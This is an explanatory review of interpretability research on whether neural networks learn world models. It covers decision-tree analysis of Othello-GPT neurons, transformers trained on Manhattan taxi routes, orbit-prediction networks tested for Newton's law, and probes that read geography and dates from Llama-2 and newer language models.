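*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, from November 2025, used decision trees instead of inspecting neurons by hand. Each tree predicts a neuron's activation through a series of yes-or-no questions about the contents of squares, the last move and the discs it flipped. The researchers fitted a tree of at most four questions in a row to each neuron, using 6,000 games. In layer 5, the trees for 913 of the 2,048 neurons had an R² above 0.7. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced the rule-like neurons in whole layers with their trees' predictions, but accuracy fell sharply when they removed those neurons or fixed them at their average values.

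A more specific test used two patterns for each of the 60 playable squares. The researchers ablated the neurons whose trees matched the first pattern. The move's probability fell by an average of 0.057 in positions where only the first pattern made it legal, compared with 0.031 where only the second did. It fell below a hundredth of its original value in 5.8% of the first group and 1.5% of the second. The difference was larger for the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 block, where the figures were 7.7% and 0.76%. The rules therefore describe what these neurons do fairly well. But in about 70% of cases across all squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability after the ablation, so the network must have other ways of finding it. Trees with four questions also miss longer rules, and the study doesn't cover mechanisms that spread changes of ownership across several moves.

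For the validation rule, many local rules together can amount to knowing the game. On an 8 × 8 board, "the move encloses at least one opposing disc" is true exactly when at least one of the patterns is present, so a complete list of patterns gives the same answer as the rule on every board. One reader of the forum report compared this to a circuit that adds numbers correctly, although each part performs a trivial operation and none looks like addition. The reader suggested that the important question is whether a short description could generate all the parts. Another reader noted that a transformer has few alternatives to local rules. By the time it has finished computing the board for one move, the result is in a late layer, where the early layers for the next move can't read it. The network therefore has to work with partly computed boards.

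A list of patterns still falls short of the rule because it doesn't cover a 10 × 10 board. It can also have gaps, which Lin and colleagues suggest might explain why Othello-GPT occasionally makes illegal predictions that a short program would never make. The update rule is even less complete, since many of the local rules behind it are only usually right.

*From States to Dynamics*, from November 2026, divides illegal moves into moves to occupied squares, moves to empty squares that enclose nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. The total probability that Othello-GPT gave to illegal moves was low early in the game but reached 7.1% at move 58. This total is much higher than the 0.01% error rate for its top prediction because it adds up many small probabilities.

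Linear probes on the network's activations could distinguish legal from illegal moves, and the three kinds of illegal move from each other. That is weak evidence for an internal law. Othello-GPT's task is to predict legal moves, so legality should be easy to find in its activations however it gets there. The researchers also built a detector that needs no labelled violations. They measured how far the activation $z_t$ moves at each step,

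$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert_2,$$

compared it with the usual distance at that point in legal games, and looked for a change between the four moves before a given move and the four beginning with it. Steps tended to become shorter after a violation. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 76% for moves that enclose nothing and 60% for moves to occupied squares. Applying the detector to features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into a few active components at a time, raised the overall figure to 75%. Violations therefore leave a trace in the activations, but the scores for legal and illegal moves overlap a good deal, and the researchers leave causal tests to later work.

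### A street map of Manhattan

For a taxi in a city, the state is the intersection it has reached, and the rules are the street layout, which determines where each turn leads. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination and a list of turns such as "N, NW, E". They trained one transformer on shortest paths, another on shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and a third on random walks.

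All three networks predicted a legal next turn almost every time. The shortest-path network found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of intersections. But a high share of legal next moves can be misleading. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. A program that picks a column at random until all are full makes a legal move more than 99% of the time without any information about the board.

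Their tests therefore use longer continuations. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved that for any two different states in a system of this kind, some sequence of moves is legal from only one of them, although the sequence may be long. In the compression test, two routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination, and the network should accept the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, two routes lead to different states. When a continuation is legal after only one of the routes, the network should accept it after that route and reject it after the other. The table gives scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns show the share of the network's routes that were valid when the researchers replaced some of its turns with random legal ones.

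| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction (recall) | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Altered shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Their algorithm added a false street only when a route required it. Even for the random-walk network, the resulting map had streets pointing in impossible directions and crossing over others. Routes from the true map, with random errors added at the same rate as the network's, produced a much better map, so occasional errors could not explain the result. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

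On the same tests in Othello, the network trained on random games scored well, while the one trained on championship games scored poorly. The championship-trained network also failed as soon as detours were introduced.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) revisited the question by examining the random-walk network's activations. For each intersection, they averaged the activations when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. By comparing new activations with the results, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

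A linear readout of the averages also predicted the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections with an R² of 0.988. In a randomly initialised network the figures were 0.534 and 0.474, perhaps because rides through neighbouring intersections share many origins and destinations. So training accounts for about half of the readout's score. Beckmann and colleagues do not show that the network uses these coordinates.

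They do show that the network uses the identity of the intersection. They chose two intersections, each one turn away from the same destination but requiring a different turn. After the taxi reached one of them, they subtracted the direction representing that intersection from the network's activation and added the direction representing the other. In 93% of 200 tests, the network then chose the turn that would have been correct from the second intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of tests with randomly chosen intersections. Directions from an ordinary linear probe worked at most 59% of the time, even though the probe identified positions with 98.1% accuracy.

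To test whether the network had learned the streets, researchers inserted an intersection's direction into otherwise averaged activations, gave the network a turn, and recorded which intersection's direction grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of 8,934 streets. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to observing the network apply a rule, because changing the encoded state and supplying a move usually produces the correct next state.

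Space has a causal role in a separate encoding that Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, which gives the direction from the taxi to its destination. To find it, they subtracted each intersection's average activation from the activations at that intersection, then sorted the results into 16 groups by the bearing of the destination. They averaged each group and subtracted the mean of all 16 averages. The first axis of the compass is the sum of these centered averages, each multiplied by the cosine of its group's bearing. The second axis is the same sum with the sine in place of the cosine.

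An activation's coordinates along the two axes give the cosine and sine of an angle, which predicted the bearing of the destination with a median error of 18.1°. When the researchers set the compass to a chosen bearing for 12 turns, the taxi travelled in that direction, again with a median error of 18.1°. Removing the compass left more than 99% of turns legal, but the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 turns away fell from 94% to 23%. Removing a random pair of directions had no effect.

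The compass is relative to the taxi, much as Othello-GPT represents the board relative to the player about to move. Someone who had found only the accurate map of coordinates might have tried to steer the taxi by editing latitude, without any evidence that the network uses latitude to steer.

Beckmann and colleagues then made the same measurements on the networks trained on shortest paths.

| Measurement | Shortest paths | Altered shortest paths | Random walks |
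|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where changing the position usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection read correctly from a turn | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Error when steering the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

A network trained on shortest paths can therefore head in roughly the right direction without having learned much of the street map. Shortest paths include few of the connections between streets and almost never show what happens after a wrong turn, while random walks show both. The random-walk set was also larger, with 91 million routes compared with 2.9 million shortest paths and 31 million altered ones, so the kind of route may not explain the whole difference. Network size doesn't explain it, since the network trained on altered shortest paths was as large as the one trained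 on random walks.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors in the random-walk network's map to how the network stores intersections. It stores them as more than 4,500 directions, but most of the variation among these lies in 244 dimensions, so many directions overlap. When the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the signal for another intersection can become the strongest, and the network may then choose an exit that doesn't exist where the taxi is. This happens mostly on long rides that are still far from their destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of those in ordinary rides but 5.4% in the mapping test, where they accounted for 57.4% of the illegal turns that ended rides.

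The compression test has a similar problem. In all 146 pairs of routes tested, the network represented the right intersection at the end of both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The errors came during the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. Adding the correct intersection's direction after every turn raised the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691, and success in a severe detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%.

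These results refute the conclusion that the random-walk network has an incoherent map, but support that conclusion for the other two networks. The random-walk network is still unreliable, since more than a quarter of the severe detour rides failed even with its position reinforced. An accurate map is of limited use if the network loses track of its position in unusual situations.

### Planetary orbits and the inductive bias probe

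A planet's position and velocity describe its state, and gravity determines how they change. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The network received the positions of the sun and planets as tokens, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values, and learned to predict the next positions. Its predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

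Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits well, by describing them as ellipses. Isaac Newton's law explained the ellipses and applied to other problems too. To find out whether their network had learned anything like Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues studied what it learned from a small amount of new data. Any learning method has to favour some patterns when it generalises from a few examples, and this preference is called its inductive bias. Their test is called the inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read activations as the probes described so far do. It has five steps.

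1. Choose a candidate state. For orbits this was the two masses, the relative position and the relative velocity.
2. Make many small datasets in which the output depends only on that state. There were 100 datasets of 100 examples, each with a different weighted sum of the state's six numbers as the output.
3. Fine-tune (train further) a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs, and measure how well the prediction for one input determines the prediction for another.
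5. Repeat the procedure with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state.

If two orbits have the same state, every function of the state has the same value for both. A network that generalises from the state should therefore make matching predictions for them, whichever function it was fine-tuned on. For two inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$, the measure in the fourth step is

$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\min_{h}\, \mathbb{E}_D\big[\ell\big(h(\hat m_D(x_i)),\, \hat m_D(x_j)\big)\big]$$

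where $\hat m_D$ is the copy fine-tuned on dataset $D$, and $\ell$ is the prediction error. The function $h$ converts one prediction into the other. In the orbit test $h$ changed nothing, so the measure was just the average squared difference between the two predictions, with a minus sign.

The network did poorly. Its copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, with 1% of the true values as training data, and the predicted forces were poor as well. Finally, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. Newton's law is

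$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and none was close to the correct law. When applied to the oracle's predictions, the same search found the correct law all five times.

The strange formulas show that the network's predictions don't follow Newton's law, but they are poor evidence that the network follows five other laws, because symbolic regression will return some formula for any set of numbers.

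The oracle also had an easier task. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the mass cancels out of its acceleration, so in these simulations its path contains almost no information about its mass. Even a model that applied Newton's laws perfectly would have to guess the mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two labelled points from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the distance to vary within a system. They also scaled the forces in our solar system so that the largest on each planet was 1. In another version, they trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses and gave it part of each trajectory's output. The results were still poor, and the best formula was $F \propto m_1/e^{r}$.

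A smaller test covered three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the other 440 strengths. Most predictions were poor. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so a model that could apply the law of gravitation when asked might still have failed because it didn't recognise that the law was relevant.

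The same method gave a low score to a transformer trained on Othello, although the board can be decoded from Othello-GPT and that network uses it. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to predict random labels assigned to boards. They then checked whether the networks gave the same label to different move sequences that led to the same board, and different labels to different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, their transformer scored 0.70 on the first test and 0.62 on the second. It was more likely to confuse two boards if they had the same legal moves. When a network fine-tuned to predict the whole board made mistakes, the board it predicted often had the same legal moves as the true one.

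This suggests that fine-tuning draws on what the network needed for its original task, which is different from what its activations contain. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by these scores it did better than the one trained on Othello. Yet the same training raised accuracy on a new task, judging which colour has more discs, from 75.4% to 95.6%, so the scores evidently don't reflect everything the network learned about the board. Beckmann and colleagues also found that the random-walk network has an accurate map and represents intersections with the same exits by similar directions. They argue that this grouping is useful because a network that confuses two such intersections will still choose a legal turn.

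### Kepler or Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attributed the orbit network's failure first to its tokens. Each of the 7,000 values for a coordinate starts with a random vector, so the network has to learn from the data which values are close together. In the trained network of Vafa and colleagues, a linear fit recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud, which would make it hard to compute a distance, let alone a force.

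In smaller experiments on waves, they found that the error in this internal map depends on the number of training tokens $D$ and the number of values $V$:

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

By this formula, rounding ten times more finely takes about 14 times as much data to get a map of the same quality. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the network plain coordinates. Small errors then built up until planets fell into the sun or flew away, but adding noise to the positions during training made the network much more stable.

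Even this network encoded the shape of the orbit more accurately than the force in Newton's law. With the last 100 positions as input, linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.9, compared with about 0.998 for the dimensions of the ellipse and a vector describing its orientation. When Liu and colleagues limited the input to the last two positions, the result reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. They call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately over long periods, even though probes recovered the force less accurately from it.

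Two positions are enough because, for a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$\vec r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\,\vec r(t) - \vec r(t-\Delta t) + \Delta t^2\,\vec a(t)$$

where $\vec r$ is the planet's position and $\vec a$ its acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and gravity supplies the rest. But the equation also makes the probe's success less surprising. The acceleration is approximately a weighted sum of the two inputs and the output, so any network that predicts accurately from two positions has the ingredients close at hand. This doesn't explain why the probes could also read the strength of the force, which isn't a weighted sum of positions. Still, Liu and colleagues rely on probes alone. Their result shows that the design of a network affects which physical variables become decodable, and leaves open whether the Newtonian network would apply the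 force to a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues had tested.

### What would count as encoding force

Every place has a known latitude, so a researcher can check a probe's output against a table. Force is harder to identify because it is defined by its relations to other quantities. The forces on a body add up to its mass times its acceleration, and two bodies pull on each other equally in opposite directions. A probe can output the correct forces for a set of orbits even if none of these relations hold inside the network.

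In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, all the planets orbit the same sun and their masses never enter the equations, so force and acceleration are the same number. A probe labelled "acceleration" would have scored exactly as well as one labelled "force". To separate the two, the data would need to include planets of different masses acted on by forces other than gravity. A researcher could then change the encoded force and check whether the predicted path bends half as much for a planet with twice the mass. Neither orbit study edited an encoding of force in this way.

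The Keplerian network presents a different risk. As long as planets follow ellipses around one sun, one can calculate the force from the ellipse and the planet's position, so a goal about force tied to those variables would seem to work. If a second star passed by, the orbit would no longer be an ellipse and that calculation would fail, but Newton's law would still give the force. Good predictions on ordinary orbits wouldn't show whether the goal depended on an encoding of the ellipse or of Newton's law. Edits that test the relations between variables could, as in the street test, which combined an encoded intersection with a turn.

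## Reading place and date from language models

Some facts about the world that ordinary text describes are easy to check, such as where a city is or when an emperor died, though nobody can write down that world's full state as they can for an Othello board or a simulated orbit. In a study that appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for such facts inside language models. Much of the later work uses their data or method. They describe positions in space and time as ingredients of a world model, but don't claim to have found a model of how events cause one another.

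### Six lists of names

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists of names with known locations or dates. They trained probes on activations at the last token of each name, 60% of the way through the layers of two Llama-2 models. The table gives the probes' R² on held-out names.

| List | Names | Linear, 7B | Linear, 70B | Nonlinear, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
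| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The world list comes from English Wikipedia and includes only places whose articles had at least 5,000 views in three years. The historical figures died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. The songs, films and books date from 1950 to 2020, and the headlines ran in the New York Times between 2010 and 2020.

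Gurnee and Tegmark prepared their data to keep the probes' task from being too easy. About a quarter of the names in the world list ended with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". They changed this to "Iowa's Dallas County", so that the probe would not read the activation at the state's name. The state is still in the name, though, and the network's attention can carry it forward to the last token. They also kept all of an artist's works together in either the training set or the test set, so a probe couldn't date a song by recognising a singer from the training set.

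The scores rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models scored higher. The Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, did markedly worse than the Llama-2 models. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute this to Pythia's smaller training set (300 billion tokens, compared with 2 trillion). For every Llama-2 model, scores were lowest on the New York list. Many of its entries are obscure schools, churches and housing blocks, and *How High Is 0.6?* found that the spelling of the names alone predicts their location about as well as the probes do.

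A nonlinear probe with a hidden layer of 256 neurons never improved R² by more than about 0.02 over a linear probe, and often lowered it. Gurnee and Tegmark regard this as strong evidence that the models encode place and time linearly, or at least that a linear probe can read them. But a network with a hidden layer can closely imitate a linear probe, so the lower scores must come from the fitting. This makes the nonlinear probe's score a poor measure of how much nonlinear information the models encode.

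They also varied the text before the names. Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude made little or no difference to the probes' scores, so the model encodes the location whether or not it is asked for it. That makes sense, because the location could help predict whatever text comes next. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores by a surprising amount, and writing the name in capitals lowered them less. For headlines, the probes did better on a full stop added after the last word than on the last word itself, perhaps because the model gathers information about a sentence there.

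### A latitude probe without latitude

The main objection to these scores, which Gurnee and Tegmark raise themselves, is that the network might store only the country each place is in. Suppose an activation holds just three 0-or-1 values, which mark whether a place is in Norway, Italy or Kenya. If the training places have an average latitude of 63 degrees in Norway, 42 in Italy and −1 in Kenya, a linear probe minimizes its error by using these averages as its weights.

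| Held-out place | True latitude | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Tromsø | 70 | 63 |
| Bergen | 60 | 63 |
| Milan | 45 | 42 |
| Palermo | 38 | 42 |
| Kisumu | 0 | −1 |
| Mombasa | −4 | −1 |

The probe's R² is 0.98, although nothing in the network represents Norway as north of Italy. That fact is in the probe's weights, which are learned from the researcher's labels.

Coarse information is also enough to score well on real data. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran new probes on Llama-2-7B with the original lists and got nearly the same scores, 0.87 for places and 0.78 for year of death. He then predicted each place's location using only the average position of its true country, which scored 0.96, well above any of the Llama-2 models. A model that encoded every place's country perfectly, and no other geographic information, would therefore have had the highest score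 in the table.

### Leaving out countries, centuries and kinds of place

If the network encodes only which country a place is in, a probe trained without places in Egypt has no useful weight for the Egypt feature. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left one country out of the training data and tested the probe on that country, then did the same with states, centuries and other blocks. They measured proximity error, the share of all predictions that land closer to a place's true position than the place's own prediction does. It is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.5 for random ones. The results below are for Llama-2-70B, averaged over all the held-out blocks of each kind.

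| Block | Error when in training data | Error when left out |
|---|---|---|
| Country (world) | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| State (United States) | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Borough (New York City) | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Century (historical figures) | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Decade (songs, films and books) | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Year (headlines) | 0.182 | 0.200 |

For countries, the error more than doubled but stayed far below that of random guessing. The probes usually placed a country left out of training in the right direction from the rest of the world, but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the network has learned its own map, and that the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude.

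This rules out a network whose only geographic features each mark a single country. But a network could also have features for the Mediterranean, deserts or places where people speak Arabic. A probe trained on Libya and Jordan could use these to put Egypt in roughly the right region even if the network doesn't encode latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a hierarchy of such features could explain their result.

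Barenholtz made the test harder by leaving whole continents out of the probes' training data. For every model and set of word vectors he tried, the probes predicted the missing coordinates less accurately than the mean of those coordinates would have, so every R² was negative. If the probes had learned directions that encode latitude and longitude everywhere, they should have worked on a new continent. The failure doesn't prove that no such directions exist, because a probe trained on four continents can fit them well with regional features, and its training doesn't favor a direction that would also work on the fifth.

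The small change for centuries is weak evidence that the probe generalizes, because most missing centuries have training data on both sides. A probe can place twelfth-century figures correctly if they resemble a mixture of figures from the eleventh and thirteenth. When Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five long periods and left out each in turn, R² for Llama-2-7B fell from 0.78 to 0.19. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, found a similar limit in commercial embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They defined a time axis by subtracting the vectors of early news articles from those of late ones. The axis ordered articles well between the two dates but was unreliable before and after them. They think it reflects how news topics drifted over the period, not a general encoding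 of time.

A probe might also combine one direction for the latitudes of cities with a separate one for the latitudes of lakes or buildings. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one kind of entry at a time out of the training data and tested the probe on it. For Llama-2-70B, the proximity error rose from 0.113 to 0.147 on the world list and stayed at 0.149 for historical figures. It rose from 0.159 to 0.271 for songs, films and books, but the predictions were still in roughly the right order, so the error was mostly an overall shift in the predicted dates for the missing kind. The model evidently uses much the same encoding for cities and landmarks. However, features that only mark which country a place is in would also pass this test, since a lake in Italy shares its country with Milan.

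Finally, they gave the probes only the few directions along which the activations vary most (the principal components), which leaves a probe little room to memorise. About a dozen components were enough to put the predictions in roughly the right order, but accurate predictions, as measured by R², required many more. Geography is therefore a prominent part of how the network's activations vary between place names. This is also compatible with the network encoding each place's country rather than its coordinates. Barenholtz found that a place's country predicts a fifth to a quarter of all the variation in the activations.

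### Inside a country and inside a century

Knowing that Tromsø and Bergen are both in Norway isn't enough to tell which is farther north, so the order of places within a country is more informative than the overall score. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predicted and the true coordinates. For Llama-2-7B, the remaining values had a correlation of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. This is better than chance but weak, and replacing every prediction with the average prediction for its country improved the overall R².

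He also removed from the activations everything that a linear formula could predict from a place's country. A probe trained on the remainder had an R² of at most 0.01 for world coordinates, but it ordered places within their countries better than the original probe had, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53, so the model stores more than countries. Differences within countries account for only 3 or 4% of the variance in the world's coordinates, so a probe trained on the whole world gains little by learning them. The original probe's weak ordering therefore understates how much information the activations contain about places' positions within their countries.

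The list of American places supports this, since Llama-2-70B reached an R² of 0.864 even though all the places are in one country. Features that only mark which of the 48 contiguous states a place is in could explain much of that score, and the place names sometimes include the state. Within New York City, the probes nearly failed, with an error of 0.433 for boroughs missing from their training data. The evidence is good for countries and regions, moderate for positions within a large country, and poor for positions within a city.

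Dates have the same problem on a larger scale. The historical figures span almost 2,800 years, and differences between centuries account for 99.6% of the variance. Llama-2-7B had an R² of 0.78 but a median error of 95 years, and no model ordered people meaningfully within a century (the correlation was at most 0.12). Probes can be much more precise over a shorter range. If release dates were spread evenly from 1950 to 2020, the score of 0.885 for songs, films and books would mean a typical error of about seven years.

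A model may have the exact date even when a probe finds only a coarse one at the end of a name. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B a name and a year and trained probes to tell whether the person was alive in that year. They used 100 people who died between 1890 and 1993. The probes did worse as the year got closer to the person's death, so they revealed no precise encoding of the date. Yet the model gave the right year of death about 91% of the time when asked. It may look up the exact year only when a question requires it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

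### Neurons that follow place and time

Because a probe is trained on the researcher's labels, Gurnee and Tegmark also examined individual neurons, whose weights come only from the model's own training. They searched for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe, and found some that tracked a place's position or an event's date across all the kinds of entry in a list. One neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

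The single-neuron result partly answers the objection that the probe supplies the geography, because no probe combines the features. But the researchers still used the labels to choose the best matches from a very large number of neurons. A neuron that responds strongly to European places, less to African ones and least to Australian ones would also correlate well with latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark treat a single neuron as a lower bound on what the model encodes and a probe as an approximate upper bound. They also pinned and ablated some of the neurons to test whether the model uses them.

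Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that the model stores positions as a mesh with several levels of detail. Each level would have a set of reference points, and the model would describe a place as a mixture of the nearest ones. A town between Milan and Zurich, for example, would partly activate the features for both cities. The coarsest level would be close to a list of regions, and finer levels would approach true coordinates. If this is right, whether the model stores country labels or a map depends on how fine the mesh is and whether places near a boundary activate the features on both sides. This would fit the results above well, but they offer it only as a conjecture.

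### Flat map or globe

A probe that predicts longitude as a single number on a straight scale puts places just either side of the 180th meridian at opposite ends of that scale. Suva in Fiji, at 178 degrees east, and Apia in Samoa, at 172 degrees west, are about 1,150 kilometres apart, but their longitudes differ by 350 degrees on the scale.

One can avoid the edge by predicting a point on a sphere instead. For latitude $\varphi$ and longitude $\lambda$, its coordinates are

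$$x = \cos\varphi\cos\lambda, \qquad y = \cos\varphi\sin\lambda, \qquad z = \sin\varphi.$$

jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, a short post on LessWrong, trained linear probes for these three numbers on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using Gurnee and Tegmark's world list. On held-out places, the predicted point was on average 535 miles from the true one, measured in a straight line through the Earth. That is roughly the distance from Paris to Berlin.

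The plotted globe doesn't show that the model's own encoding is round, because a probe can put Norway, Italy and Kenya in the right places on a sphere by giving each country feature three weights instead of one. jacob_drori also dropped about 7,000 places whose country the model couldn't name, which left the places where country features work best.

A good flat map is weak evidence that the encoding is flat. Suppose a network stores places on the equator only as $x$ and $y$ coordinates on a circle. A linear probe for longitude gets an R² of just 0.61 if the places are spread evenly around the Earth, but 0.95 if they all lie within 120 degrees of Greenwich. Few well-known places are near the date line, so a linear probe could easily recover a good flat map from a round encoding.

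Comparing shapes on the same activations is a better test. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, did this for cities in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2b. For each candidate shape, they calculated the distance $d_{ij}$ that should separate cities $i$ and $j$. They then trained a linear projection $W$ to reproduce these distances from the activations $x_i$ and $x_j$, and measured the mismatch on held-out cities:

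$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\lVert Wx_i - Wx_j\rVert - d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}$$

The sphere fitted best in all three models, with a score ($-\log S$) between 2.1 and 2.3, compared with 1.8 to 2.1 for the other shapes. The agreement between the models is some evidence for the sphere, but the margins are small, and Tiblias and colleagues warn that scores on this measure are often close together. They also suggest that a model may hold several shapes at once and use different ones for different tasks.

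Feuerstein and colleagues looked directly for the loop in longitude. From the same world list, they took populated places whose Wikipedia articles had more than 2.5 million views and divided them into three stretches: Manhattan to Budapest, Budapest to Tokyo, and Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan. They projected the cities' vectors from a Google embedding model onto an axis and compared the order with the true one, using a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement. The correlations were 0.79, 0.45 and 0.85 respectively, highest on the stretch that crosses the date line. They say only that the model may be capturing a circular longitude. They are right to be cautious, because a straight axis from East Asia to America will order the Pacific stretch well if it just separates the continents, and the prompts included the name of the country. Showing a loop would require finding a single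 plane in which all three stretches join up.

Calendar dates give clearer evidence that models can represent a quantity as a loop. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) plotted vectors from an OpenAI embedding model along their main directions of variation, without using any labels. The days of the year formed a closed loop, with December next to January. In GPT-2 small, the years of the twentieth century lay along a curve. The dates were written in the input, so the result shows how a model arranges a quantity it is given, but not whether it can infer one.

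A model can in principle build a map from nothing but statements about pairs of places. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, invented 1,024 places on a grid 100 kilometres wide and trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on sentences that gave the distance $d$ and compass bearing $\alpha$ from one place to another. Each sentence amounts to a step on the map:

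$$x_j - x_i = d\sin\alpha, \qquad y_j - y_i = d\cos\alpha$$

Enough of these steps determine every place's position relative to the others. After training, a nonlinear probe located held-out places to within 1.2 kilometres on average. Before training, the error was 39 kilometres, about the same as always guessing the centre of the grid. Even when the model trained on only 40% of the pairs, the error was 2.1 kilometres. Ordinary text rarely gives exact bearings, so this result shows that a model can learn positions this way, but not that Llama-2 did.

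The shape of such a map depends on the task the model is trained to do. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on geometry questions about 5,075 real cities, identified only by code numbers. A model that learned distances arranged the cities in threads, one that learned angles arranged them on a sheet, and one that learned compass directions split them into separate clusters. A linear probe could recover the coordinates from most of these models, so probing alone would have missed these differences. Park writes that "linear probing only surfaces what we look for". When one model learned all seven tasks, the map was visible without a probe, in the main directions along which the model's internal representations varied. However, Park's world and the invented grid are both flat, so neither experiment can show whether a language model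 would form a globe.

### Newer models

Few researchers have repeated this work on recent models, and those repeats are partial. Barenholtz used Llama-2 and Pythia again. The globe post and the comparison of shapes used newer models, but neither left out whole countries. The comparison of shapes also covered dates, times and durations, but most of its prompts stated them. Bai and colleagues applied Gurnee and Tegmark's time probe to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9b and again recovered a broad order of dates. Asking the model to play a historical character made the predictions worse. *The Other Mind* (2025) trained probes on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters, but the prompts contained the years as digits.

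The closest recent counterpart to the New York list is *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026), which used descriptions of locations in Los Angeles. The study grouped the models' activations and coloured a map of the city by group. For models without extra training on the task, the colours were scattered almost at random. Models trained to take location into account produced continuous areas of colour, and probes located places more accurately from their activations. Newer models don't seem to learn a detailed map of a city from ordinary training, or at least not one that this test can detect.

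## How much of the map is already in word statistics

Some of the geography and history that probes recover from Llama-2 is also in counts of which words occur near each other. Newspapers mention Memphis with Nashville more often than with Seattle. Places in the same region share languages, institutions and neighbours, and people who lived at the same time share wars, rulers and vocabulary. A probe might therefore do well using only these counts, without a language model.

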